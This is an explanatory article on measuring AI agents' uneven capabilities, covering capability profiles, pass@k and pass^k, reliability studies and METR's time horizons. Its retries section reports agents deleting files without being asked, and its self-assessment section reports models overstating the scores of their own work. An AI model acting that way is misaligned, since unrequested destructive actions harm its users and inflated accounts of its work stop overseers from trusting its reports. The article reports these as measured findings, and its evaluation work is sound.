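# Measuring AI agents that succeed at some tasks and fail at others, and why their progress is hard to forecast

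## Tasks, success rates and uneven capability profiles

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, together with the software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can open files, run programs, read the error messages and try again until it has finished a job or given up. Evaluators want to know how much of some line of work an agent can do, and forecasters want to know how much it will do in a year or two. Both questions are hard to answer because agents complete some kinds of work reliably and fail at others, the boundary between the two is not where a person would expect it, and each test covers only part of the work that matters.

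The task distribution of a line of work is all the tasks that belong to it, each weighted by how often it occurs or how much time it takes. The weights of the different kinds of task make up the task mix. Nobody can test an agent on the whole distribution, so evaluators assemble a task set, which is a sample of tasks with instructions and a way of grading the result. Coverage is the share of the distribution that the task set represents. An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts, on one task or a group of tasks, that meet a stated standard. Its capability profile lists a separate success rate for each kind of task.

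Occupational catalogues give some idea of how large a task distribution is. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues took 609 tasks from the 27 computer occupations in O*NET, a standard American description of jobs. They weighted each task by the product of its importance, relevance and frequency. One of these tasks, "Coordinate monitoring of networks or systems for security breaches or intrusions", covers thousands of different working days. Six language models then rated how much time or money an expert could save on each task with a model's help, and the ratings varied from task to task even within one occupation. The ratings are models' opinions, and human experts checked a subset, so they are better evidence of the shape of the distribution than of what agents can do in it.

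Every evaluation is a partial sample, partly because task sets are small and partly because of how tasks are selected. Selection is probably the bigger problem. A task is included only if someone can write it down, put what the agent needs to know into files, and grade the outcome at an acceptable cost. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes a colleague who manages her research centre's finances. The colleague has to use several awkward university portals, find guidance in scattered and sometimes outdated documents, and know whom to ask for an exception. Nobody can paste all of that into a model. Leaving such work out biases a task set towards tidy work, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not reduce that bias.

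### An invented researcher

Consider an invented example, with invented numbers, of a researcher who runs experiments on a cluster of computers. She spends 50% of her hours on monitoring (watching the experiments and noticing when one has gone wrong), 30% on analyzing the results, and 20% on infrastructure code, the software that keeps the experiments running on many machines. One agent has an uneven profile, with success rates that vary across these kinds of work, while another has the same success rate on all three.

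| Kind of work | Hours in every 100 | Uneven agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 50 | 80% | 63% |
| Analysis | 30 | 60% | 63% |
| Infrastructure code | 20 | 25% | 63% |
| Weighted average | | 63% | 63% |

The average success rate, weighted by share of the hours, is 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 40% + 18% + 5% = 63%.

Both agents fail at 37 of every 100 hours of work, but their failures are distributed differently. The uneven agent fails at 15 hours of infrastructure code, which makes up only a fifth of the work, while the even agent's largest share of failures is 18.5 hours of monitoring. If the researcher hands over a kind of work only when the agent succeeds at three quarters of it or more, because below that the checking wears her out, she gives the uneven agent all of the monitoring and the even agent nothing. If she lowers her threshold to one half, the even agent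 gets everything and completes 63 hours' worth, while the uneven agent gets only monitoring and analysis and completes 58. Which agent is more useful to her therefore depends on her threshold, and the 63% average they share doesn't show this. The average also doesn't resolve disagreements about the uneven agent. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice largely determines their outlook. For the uneven agent, the first group would correctly cite its 80% success rate on monitoring, and the second would correctly cite its 25% on infrastructure code.

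All this assumes that the researcher knows the profile. If she doesn't, she assigns tasks blindly and gets 63% from either agent. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a model as a patchwork of competent "pockets" and error-prone "holes", and argues that even a model with a very good average can be hard to use productively when its user cannot tell whether a task falls in a pocket or a hole. Small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip the result.

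The average also depends on whether she counts hours or tasks. Her 100 hours might contain 200 monitoring checks of a quarter of an hour each, ten analyses of three hours and two infrastructure jobs of ten hours. If she counts tasks, the uneven agent's average rises from 63% to about 79%, because 200 of the 212 tasks are monitoring checks, while the even agent's average stays at 63%. The choice of weights therefore matters when an agent's profile is uneven, and a published average that doesn't state its weights is hard to interpret.

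An evaluator building a task set for this job might leave out infrastructure code, because testing it takes a cluster and perhaps a week of waiting before the faults show. The task set would then cover at most 80% of her hours, and the uneven agent would score 72.5% on what remains (58 hours out of 80). The grading would be correct, but for a different job from hers, and a reader who saw the score without the task list couldn't tell.

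Each entry in a capability profile is an average, so it can hide variation just as a single overall score does. The 60% for analysis could come from an equal mix of routine plots, at 90%, and results that contradict each other, at 30%. How finely to divide the work is a judgement call, because using too few categories hides weak spots and using too many makes the profile unreadable. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares several ways to divide it. Frameworks from psychology offer ten to twenty broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, while the European Commission's catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries.

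### The consultants' experiment and the "jagged frontier"

Morris and colleagues trace the observation that machines have unexpected strengths and weaknesses to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remarked in 1988 that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues named this kind of uneven ability the "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper that *Organization Science* published in March 2026.

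Their experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the design and the main figures. The researchers first measured how well each consultant did without help. They then randomly assigned each one to work with no AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

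The consultants did two kinds of assignment, both close to their daily work. One involved developing a new product and bringing it to market, which required ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. On this assignment, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher in quality. Consultants who scored in the lower half at baseline improved by 31%, and those in the upper half improved by 11%.

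The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which consultants had to interpret spreadsheet figures using subtle clues in interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the short training in prompting. The two AI groups averaged about 65%, 19 percentage points below the group without AI. The model handled the numbers correctly but missed the clues in the interviews, and the consultants who used it tended to trust its analysis and reach the wrong conclusion.

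The study classed the product assignment as inside the frontier and the brand case as outside it. GPT-4 wrote as fluently about the brand as about the product, so its output didn't reveal the difference. The consultants, like the invented researcher who doesn't know her agent's profile, didn't know which tasks the model would fail, but they also had a reason to overrate it because it did well on other work.

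The study's 19-point figure comes from a single case and a model that newer ones replaced long ago. It measures consultants working with a model, whereas a success rate as defined above measures the agent alone. The experiment also does not estimate how much consulting work lies on each side of the frontier, which a weighted average would need. It did establish that one ordinary job includes tasks on both sides, and that experienced people who were paid to get it right could not reliably tell which were which.

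The frontier has also moved since, so a capability profile needs a date as well as a list of tasks. Ethan Mollick, one of the study's authors, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that hard mathematics, which was outside the frontier until recently, is now well inside it. He attributes this to developers concentrating on weaknesses that hold up everything else, and says that fixing one can open up a whole area of work at once. He names memory as a remaining weakness, since models do not permanently learn from new tasks as a person does.

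### Uneven by comparison with people

Differences between success rates don't by themselves make an agent's profile surprising, because some tasks are harder than others. The uneven agent succeeds at 80% of monitoring tasks, 60% of analysis tasks and 25% of infrastructure coding tasks, but this profile would be unremarkable if human researchers had the same success rates.

Morris and colleagues define jaggedness relative to people, calling it "inherently anthropocentric". They count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, whatever its overall level. They use groups of people as the baseline because every individual is uneven too. If human researchers scored 80%, 60% and 25% on the three tasks in the example, the even agent, which scores 63% on each, would be the jagged one. It would be behind people at monitoring and far ahead of them at infrastructure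 code.

Morris and colleagues compare Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two benchmarks. On a mathematics competition for strong school students, the model averaged 13.2 points out of 15, against 6.24 for the human contestants. On a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, it solved 41%, against a human average of 64.2%. The puzzles were therefore harder than the competition for the model but easier for people. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 and 75%, which put it above the human average on the puzzles as well. Two benchmarks are far too few to characterise a model, and they offer the figures only to illustrate a method, which then condenses such a profile into a single index of jaggedness.

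Uneven capabilities in AI models surprise people because they expect someone who can do a hard task to be able to do easier ones. Toner gives the example of leading models from 2024 that answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In people, the first ability comes with the second, and an evaluator who tests only the hard task assumes the same is true of models. Because an agent's success on one kind of task is weaker evidence about the next kind than human experience suggests, gaps in an evaluation's coverage matter more.

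### Proposed causes

Most explanations of this unevenness start with how developers train the models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in a review of 2025 that very different pressures shaped human brains and language models (reproduced in Weichart, 2026, *2025 LLM Year in Review*). Evolution shaped the brain for survival in a tribe, while training shapes a model to imitate human text, collect rewards on mathematical puzzles and win users' votes, so there was little reason to expect the same pattern of strengths.

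Models are first trained to imitate text, which favours subjects people have written about at length. The training data contains little of the knowledge that people pass on by showing each other, or that is part of one office's habits.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes how reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became a major later stage of training in 2025. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Repeated over many mathematical and programming problems, this produces what look like reasoning strategies, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. It also produces sharp gains in ability on problems close to those a program can check. Similarly, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws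 mainly on interviews with experts and reports expert-level results in some areas of mathematics and coding, but weaker results where success is hard to verify. A strategic decision, for example, may take years to show its consequences, and even then nobody can say for certain which action caused them.

Some programming is still hard for agents. A test can check a short function in a second, but a fault in the invented researcher's infrastructure code might appear only after days on many machines, under conditions that nobody wrote down. Toner also lists causes other than ease of checking: whether the necessary context fits into text, whether someone is trying to trick the system, and whether the work is physical. On physical work, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

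Training on checkable rewards would explain the pattern well, but the evidence for this explanation is still mainly that it fits. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different training data may make a profile more even, while training on verifiable rewards may make it less even. They propose measuring profiles at several stages of development to find out. Evaluators and developers both prefer tasks that a program can grade. If the explanation is right, the tasks that are easiest to include in a task set also provide the most training signal, so scores on them will tend to be higher than the success rate across the whole distribution of tasks.

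Anyone who wants to forecast from a profile has to simplify it first, which raises three questions. What information is lost when 80%, 60% and 25% are combined into a single number? How does that number change when the task mix changes, for instance because the researcher has handed over her monitoring and now spends most of her day on infrastructure code? And if an agent succeeds at 63% of her work, how much more does she get done?

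## What repeated attempts at the same task reveal

The 80%, 60% and 25% in the invented researcher's profile are averages over many tasks, and even a finer profile would not show how results vary when the agent repeats the same task. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent that spots a fault on one attempt may miss it on the next. A success rate of 50% can therefore mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half.

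The researcher would retry jobs that the coin-flip agent failed, but she couldn't rely on any single result. Once she has learned which tasks the all-or-nothing agent can do, she can predict whether it will succeed, so she would give it those tasks and do the others herself instead of retrying them.

A standard piece of statistics separates the two cases. Let p be the agent's probability of success on one particular task. Pick a task at random, let the agent try it once, and record 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of that record is

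E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

where E stands for the average over tasks. The first term comes from chance within a task, and it remains even when the user knows exactly which task she is handing over. The second comes from differences between tasks, and a user who knows the tasks can plan around it. The two terms always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate, so a published average fixes their sum and leaves the split open. For both agents the sum is 0.25. All of it is in the first term for the coin-flip agent and in the second for the all-or-nothing agent.

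Real agents are somewhere in between. Suppose the researcher's 60% for analysis does come from equal numbers of routine plots, with a 90% success rate, and contradictory results, with a 30% success rate. The variance is then 0.24, of which 0.15 comes from chance within tasks and 0.09 from the difference between the two kinds of analysis.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Two measures show the difference. Pass@k ("pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. If the attempts are independent and p is the probability of success on a single attempt at a given task, pass@k is E[1 − (1 − p)^k] and pass^k is E[p^k], where E is the average over tasks. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

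| Agent | One attempt | Variance within tasks | Variance between tasks | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Researcher's analysis work (90% and 30%) | 60% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 97.1% | 21.5% |

As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent can ever complete, and pass^k approaches the share that it never fails.

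Pass@k came into use for code generation, where a program can run tests on every candidate and keep one that works. It suits any job in which someone can easily recognise a success and the failures do no harm. Pass^k suits jobs in which every result takes effect. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with customer service in mind, since a company that answers the same request thousands of times needs more than one good answer in eight. The plain average is the right figure for a user who will run the agent once and accept the result. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the average to measure typical performance when it gave seven coding agents five runs at each of seven machine-learning tasks. It reported the best-run scores in an appendix.

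### How many attempts, and how many tasks

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If six of eight attempts succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 54%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, but this shortcut is too high on average. The estimate for pass@k is the share of groups that contain at least one success. Both methods require n to be at least k, so three runs are too few to estimate pass^8 this way.

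More attempts at each task do not make up for a shortage of tasks. If an agent attempts each of T tasks n times, and p is its chance of success on a given task, the variance of its average score as an estimate for the whole task distribution is [Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n]/T. With 100 tasks and eight attempts at each, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for the coin-flip agent, which has a 50% chance on every task, and 5 points for the all-or-nothing agent, which always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. Eighty attempts at each task would cut the first error to 0.6 points but leave the second at 5, because repeating a task whose result never changes adds no information.

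Actual task sets are closer to the second case. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks, 2,912 runs in all. The best model's average still has a 95% interval from 46.2% to 63.0%. Resampling the attempts as well as the tasks changed the intervals by at most 0.3 points, because scores varied far more between tasks than between attempts at the same task.

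It takes many attempts to show that an agent almost never fails, even on tasks it handles well. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared 12 junior accountants with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on four well-defined accounting tasks. The model scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, while the accountants ranged from 0% to about 90%, so agents are not always less consistent than people. But even if the model had the same success rate on every attempt, 20 successes out of 20 would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was above roughly 86%. An agent with an 86% success rate has a 30% chance of completing eight attempts without a failure.

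### Measured consistency

τ-bench puts an agent in the place of a shop's or airline's service desk. The agent has a database and a written policy, another language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has the necessary information. From one attempt to the next the facts stay the same and only the conversation varies. In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. People usually quote that drop to show how fragile the agent was. It was fragile, but with a 61% chance on every task its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the result also shows that some tasks were much safer than others.

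In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on professional work. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks, each with a project folder of emails, spreadsheets and documents. Experts estimated that the tasks would take them an hour or two on average. Eight agents tried every task eight times, and an attempt counted as a success only if it met every criterion. The table shows results for four of the agents as of January 2026.

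| Model | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 | pass^8 divided by one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 0.35 |

The last column shows the chance that, if one attempt at a task succeeds, the other seven do too. This ratio comes from *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service test in Southeast Asian languages, which reports it for three attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same single-attempt success rate, but the chance is about a half for one and a third for the other. GPT-5.2 leads if someone can identify a successful attempt, while Gemini 3 Flash leads if every attempt has to succeed.

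Gemini 3 Flash failed 63% of the tasks on every attempt, completed 13% every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 23%, where it succeeded about 45% of the time. Judging from the published confidence interval for its average, roughly 70% of the variance was between tasks and 30% was between attempts at the same task. Most of this agent's failures were therefore not due to chance, and more attempts would not have turned them into successes.

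Grading errors also distort these measures. The language model that graded APEX-Agents wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that an agent had met, judged against human labels. This hardly matters for one attempt, but a pass^8 figure depends on about 32 such judgements per task. If the errors were independent, a task that the agent always completed would be graded as passing all eight attempts only 54% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, since the same criterion tends to confuse the grader in the same way, but some of the measured inconsistency may come from the grader. Faulty answer keys can instead make an agent look more consistent than it is, because a task with a wrong key can look like one that the agent reliably fails. Later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench.

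The APEX-Agents scores are already out of date. Mercor, the company behind the test, revised it in September 2026, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now has Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on a single attempt. Changes in consistency are harder to determine, because Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists 240 tasks with three runs each but reports only single-attempt success and a mean score. Together, these two figures can't capture "end-to-end task reliability", although Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says they do. An average of 82.4% is compatible with any pass^8 from 21% (if all tasks are equally hard for the agent) to 82.4% (if its result on each task never changes).

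The broadest study of whether agents become more reliable as they become more accurate comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people:

- consistency, whether the agent behaves the same way on the same task
- robustness, whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that fail
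- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, how often it breaks a rule and how much harm follows

They measured these with twelve metrics on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA set and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors, five times each. Where they could, they turned off random word choice, so the remaining differences between runs came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load.

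Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many gave worse results when someone rephrased the request. All models, including the newest, had low consistency of outcome.

The study's measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. This equals 1 − 4E[p(1 − p)], where E[p(1 − p)] is the first term of the variance split. The coin-flip agent would score 0, while the all-or-nothing agent and an agent that fails every task would both score 1. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time has improved, but its consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways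 of reaching a solution, but some of the difference could come from how consistency is calculated. The study also covers only two task sets, with one software set-up for each.

Whether repeated attempts count as having the same result also depends on the grading standard. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) is a set of 100 everyday tasks. In one, agents had to choose a restaurant for a dinner party from conflicting records and name the files that supported the choice. Of 531 attempts across models and software set-ups, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Most of the rest failed because they left out a source. With the same model, this omission alone caused eight of nine attempts to fail in one set-up and one of nine in another. An evaluator who pooled the two set-ups would mistake a difference between the programs for chance.

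### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An unreliable agent would be much easier to use if it flagged the tasks it was going to fail. Calibration means that stated confidence matches results on average, so that work reported with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that confidence is higher on successes than on failures. An agent that reports 60% confidence on every task and succeeds on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

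OWE-Bench tests self-assessment on much longer work. Its tasks include speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and reconstructing machine parts from drawings, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The agent can test its solution on the cases it receives, but is scored on hidden ones. Scores measure the quality of the solution, not a success rate, and there is no pass mark. A score of 0 means the solution is no better than the starting one, and 100 represents an estimate of what is attainable.

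After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the same model the task instructions and the log of the run, and asked it to forecast the hidden score. All 14 models forecast too high. The average overestimate was 21 points, with Beam 1.0 the lowest at 13 and Gemini 4 Argon the highest at 40. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 55% of the time, and when they missed, the true score was nearly always below the range.

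The forecasts were too high mainly because they underestimated how much scores would fall on unfamiliar cases. Solutions scored about 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, but the models predicted a drop of only 5.5. On two tasks that asked for a method to work on new machines or in new regions, the forecasts were between 75 and 82 and the results between 24 and 33. In half of the runs, the agent had noted that its work might not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated.

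Some of the overestimate may come from how the tasks were selected. The evaluators rejected tasks on which a frontier agent already did well, which favours tasks that are harder than they look, so the 21-point overestimate may not carry over to ordinary engineering. The forecasts were somewhat useful for ranking a model's attempts, but much less useful for judging whether any of them was good. Choosing among eight attempts by the model's own forecast captured 41% of the improvement that choosing with hindsight would have brought.

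### Retries and checking

Someone who builds products with agents might reply that this inconsistency matters little, because they can run an agent several times, check the results and keep a good one. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and the check is perfect, eight attempts are enough 99.6% of the time. Programmers do something similar every day, and Rabanser and colleagues credit human review with making coding assistants popular despite their unreliability.

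Retries can only remove the effect of chance within a task, though. They don't help with the 63% of APEX-Agents tasks that Gemini 3 Flash failed in all eight attempts. Their value also depends heavily on the test used to check each attempt. Suppose the researcher has a quick test that accepts every correct analysis and rejects four in five wrong ones. On contradictory results, where the agent succeeds 30% of the time, an attempt passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and only 0.3/0.44, or 68%, of the analyses that pass are right. Allowing up to eight attempts raises the chance that one passes to 99%, but the one that passes is still right only 68% of the time. On routine plots, 98% of the analyses that pass the same test are right, so the test is less reliable on the harder task, where she needs it more.

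OWE-Bench shows how much the quality of the check varies between tasks. On the hidden cases, a random attempt averaged 25.8 points, the attempt that scored best on the provided cases averaged 32.2, and the attempt that proved best in hindsight averaged 38.0. Choosing by the score on the provided cases therefore gave about half the improvement over a random attempt that perfect choice would have given. It gave nearly all of that improvement on chess puzzles and one low-level programming task, but none on detecting faults in unfamiliar machines, where every attempt had a perfect score on the provided cases. In software engineering, about one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden workloads. Cole and colleagues also gave agents an extra hour and told them to validate each change against the provided cases, but the hidden scores did not improve.

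Retries also take time. In a randomised test with two models and five tasks, a single full-length run beat the better-looking of two half-length runs by 5.7 points. Choosing the better short run with hindsight would have narrowed the gap to 3.4 points.

Some attempts have effects that a second try does not undo, such as a refund sent to the wrong customer. In the APEX-Agents runs, agents deleted files without being asked in 36 of 30,720 attempts. This is rare, but an evaluator can restore the files and a law firm may not be able to. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can therefore be a good assistant but, as Rabanser and colleagues put it, "an unacceptable autonomous system".

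Inconsistency is harmless when someone can detect a failure easily and before it does damage. The hypothetical researcher can do this with a routine plot, which she can judge at a glance, but not with infrastructure code whose faults take a week to show. Monitoring is the worst case, even though the agent scores highest on it, at 80%. When the agent misses a broken experiment, it reports nothing, so she can find out only by watching the experiment herself, which takes up the hours she meant to save.

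## The time horizon: turning a profile into a length of task

The invented researcher's uneven agent does worse on longer jobs. It succeeds at 80% of the quarter-hour monitoring checks, 60% of the three-hour analyses and 25% of the ten-hour infrastructure jobs. If success generally falls with length in this way, the whole profile can be summarized by the length at which the success rate drops to 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in March 2025 and calls it the 50% time horizon.

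A length is easier to picture than a score, and one chart can hold models from many years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These are the times a skilled person takes to do the tasks, so they measure how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

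### From attempts to a horizon

The task set that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest somewhat under 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can grade the result.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, with much the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, compared with two and a half for an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings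 and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR then runs each agent on every task, usually six or eight times, and records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Many tasks closely resemble one another, so METR sorts them into 79 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task.

The last step is to fit a curve. Alexander Barry sets it out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR. In base-2 logarithms, the agent's probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

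P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

The fitting procedure picks the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b determines how fast success falls with each doubling of length. If b is 0.6, the agent succeeds at 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon and at 35% of tasks twice as long. (Barry uses natural logarithms, which turn a slope of 0.6 into 0.87.)

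The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which b(log2 h − log2 t) equals ln 4, or 1.386. With b = 0.6, t is 2.31 doublings below h, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Slopes differ between models. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. The 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which implies a slope of roughly 0.4.

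The researcher can do the same with her uneven agent, giving her three kinds of work equal weight. The best fit has a horizon of 3.0 hours and a slope of 0.45. The fitted success rates are 83%, 50% and 32%, compared with true rates of 80%, 60% and 25%. The curve is a fair summary, with errors of up to ten points. The even agent succeeds at 63% of tasks, whatever their length. Its curve is flat and never crosses 50%, so it has no horizon, although its average success rate over her hours is the same as the uneven agent's.

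A time horizon is informative only where longer tasks are harder for agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found this pattern in its tasks, where the time a task took humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR attributed this to agents struggling to string many steps together, though they often have the skills for each one.

### Half-lives and high reliability

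The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler formula in 2025 that takes this explanation literally. Suppose that every minute of a task carries the same small risk of a mistake from which the agent doesn't recover. Its probability of getting through a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of ten-hour tasks, 25% of twenty-hour tasks and 12.5% of thirty-hour tasks. The formula has no separate slope to estimate, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate.

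| Required success rate | Longest task under constant risk | Longest task under METR's curve with b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

Both columns describe an agent with a ten-hour horizon, and both show that a 50% horizon is little assurance to someone who needs reliability. The columns differ by a factor of three in the bottom row, and METR's data aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth. Barry tried a Weibull survival curve, a more flexible version of Ord's formula in which the risk may rise or fall as a task goes on. He left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest, and the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's own.

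Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require a far larger task set. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each range of lengths, which is more than METR had across all lengths. Far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty, since an agent that always failed 2% of tasks because of broken grading would have a 99% horizon of zero. Extending the fitted curve to 99% isn't a reliable substitute. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two published horizons imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, a figure that reflects the choice of formula more than the model's ability.

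Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the headline figure is beside the point because the models' main problem is reliability, which a 50% bar doesn't test. Kwa largely agrees that people can't use a 50% horizon to decide what to delegate, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Marcus adds that even the strongest models have plenty of room for improvement if the bar is 80% or 95%. That is true, but the 80% horizon isn't measured independently of the 50% horizon. Both come from a formula with only two parameters, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon by changing the slope.

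The 50% horizon has the same defect at the other end, since it can fall when an agent becomes more reliable on easy tasks. Barry took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered record is strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Under a steep curve, failures on trivial tasks would be almost impossible, so a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper.

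### Tasks of the same length

The curve assigns one success rate to all tasks of a given length. The researcher's routine plots and her contradictory results are both three-hour analyses, so the curve doesn't show the difference between the agent's success rates on them.

Real profiles are more extreme. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier task set. METR reports that, of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each run, all six runs of a task would have given the same result only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often repeated runs of one model on one task all gave the same result, across all 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's type of curve implies that this should happen in about 60% of cases, but it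 happened in 83%.

This also counts against a literal reading of Ord's model. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, an agent that repeated a task close to its horizon would nearly always pass on some attempts and fail on others. In fact, much of what decides the outcome is fixed when the agent receives the task. The decay formula could still describe the average over many tasks, just as a smooth mortality curve describes a population whose members differ in health.

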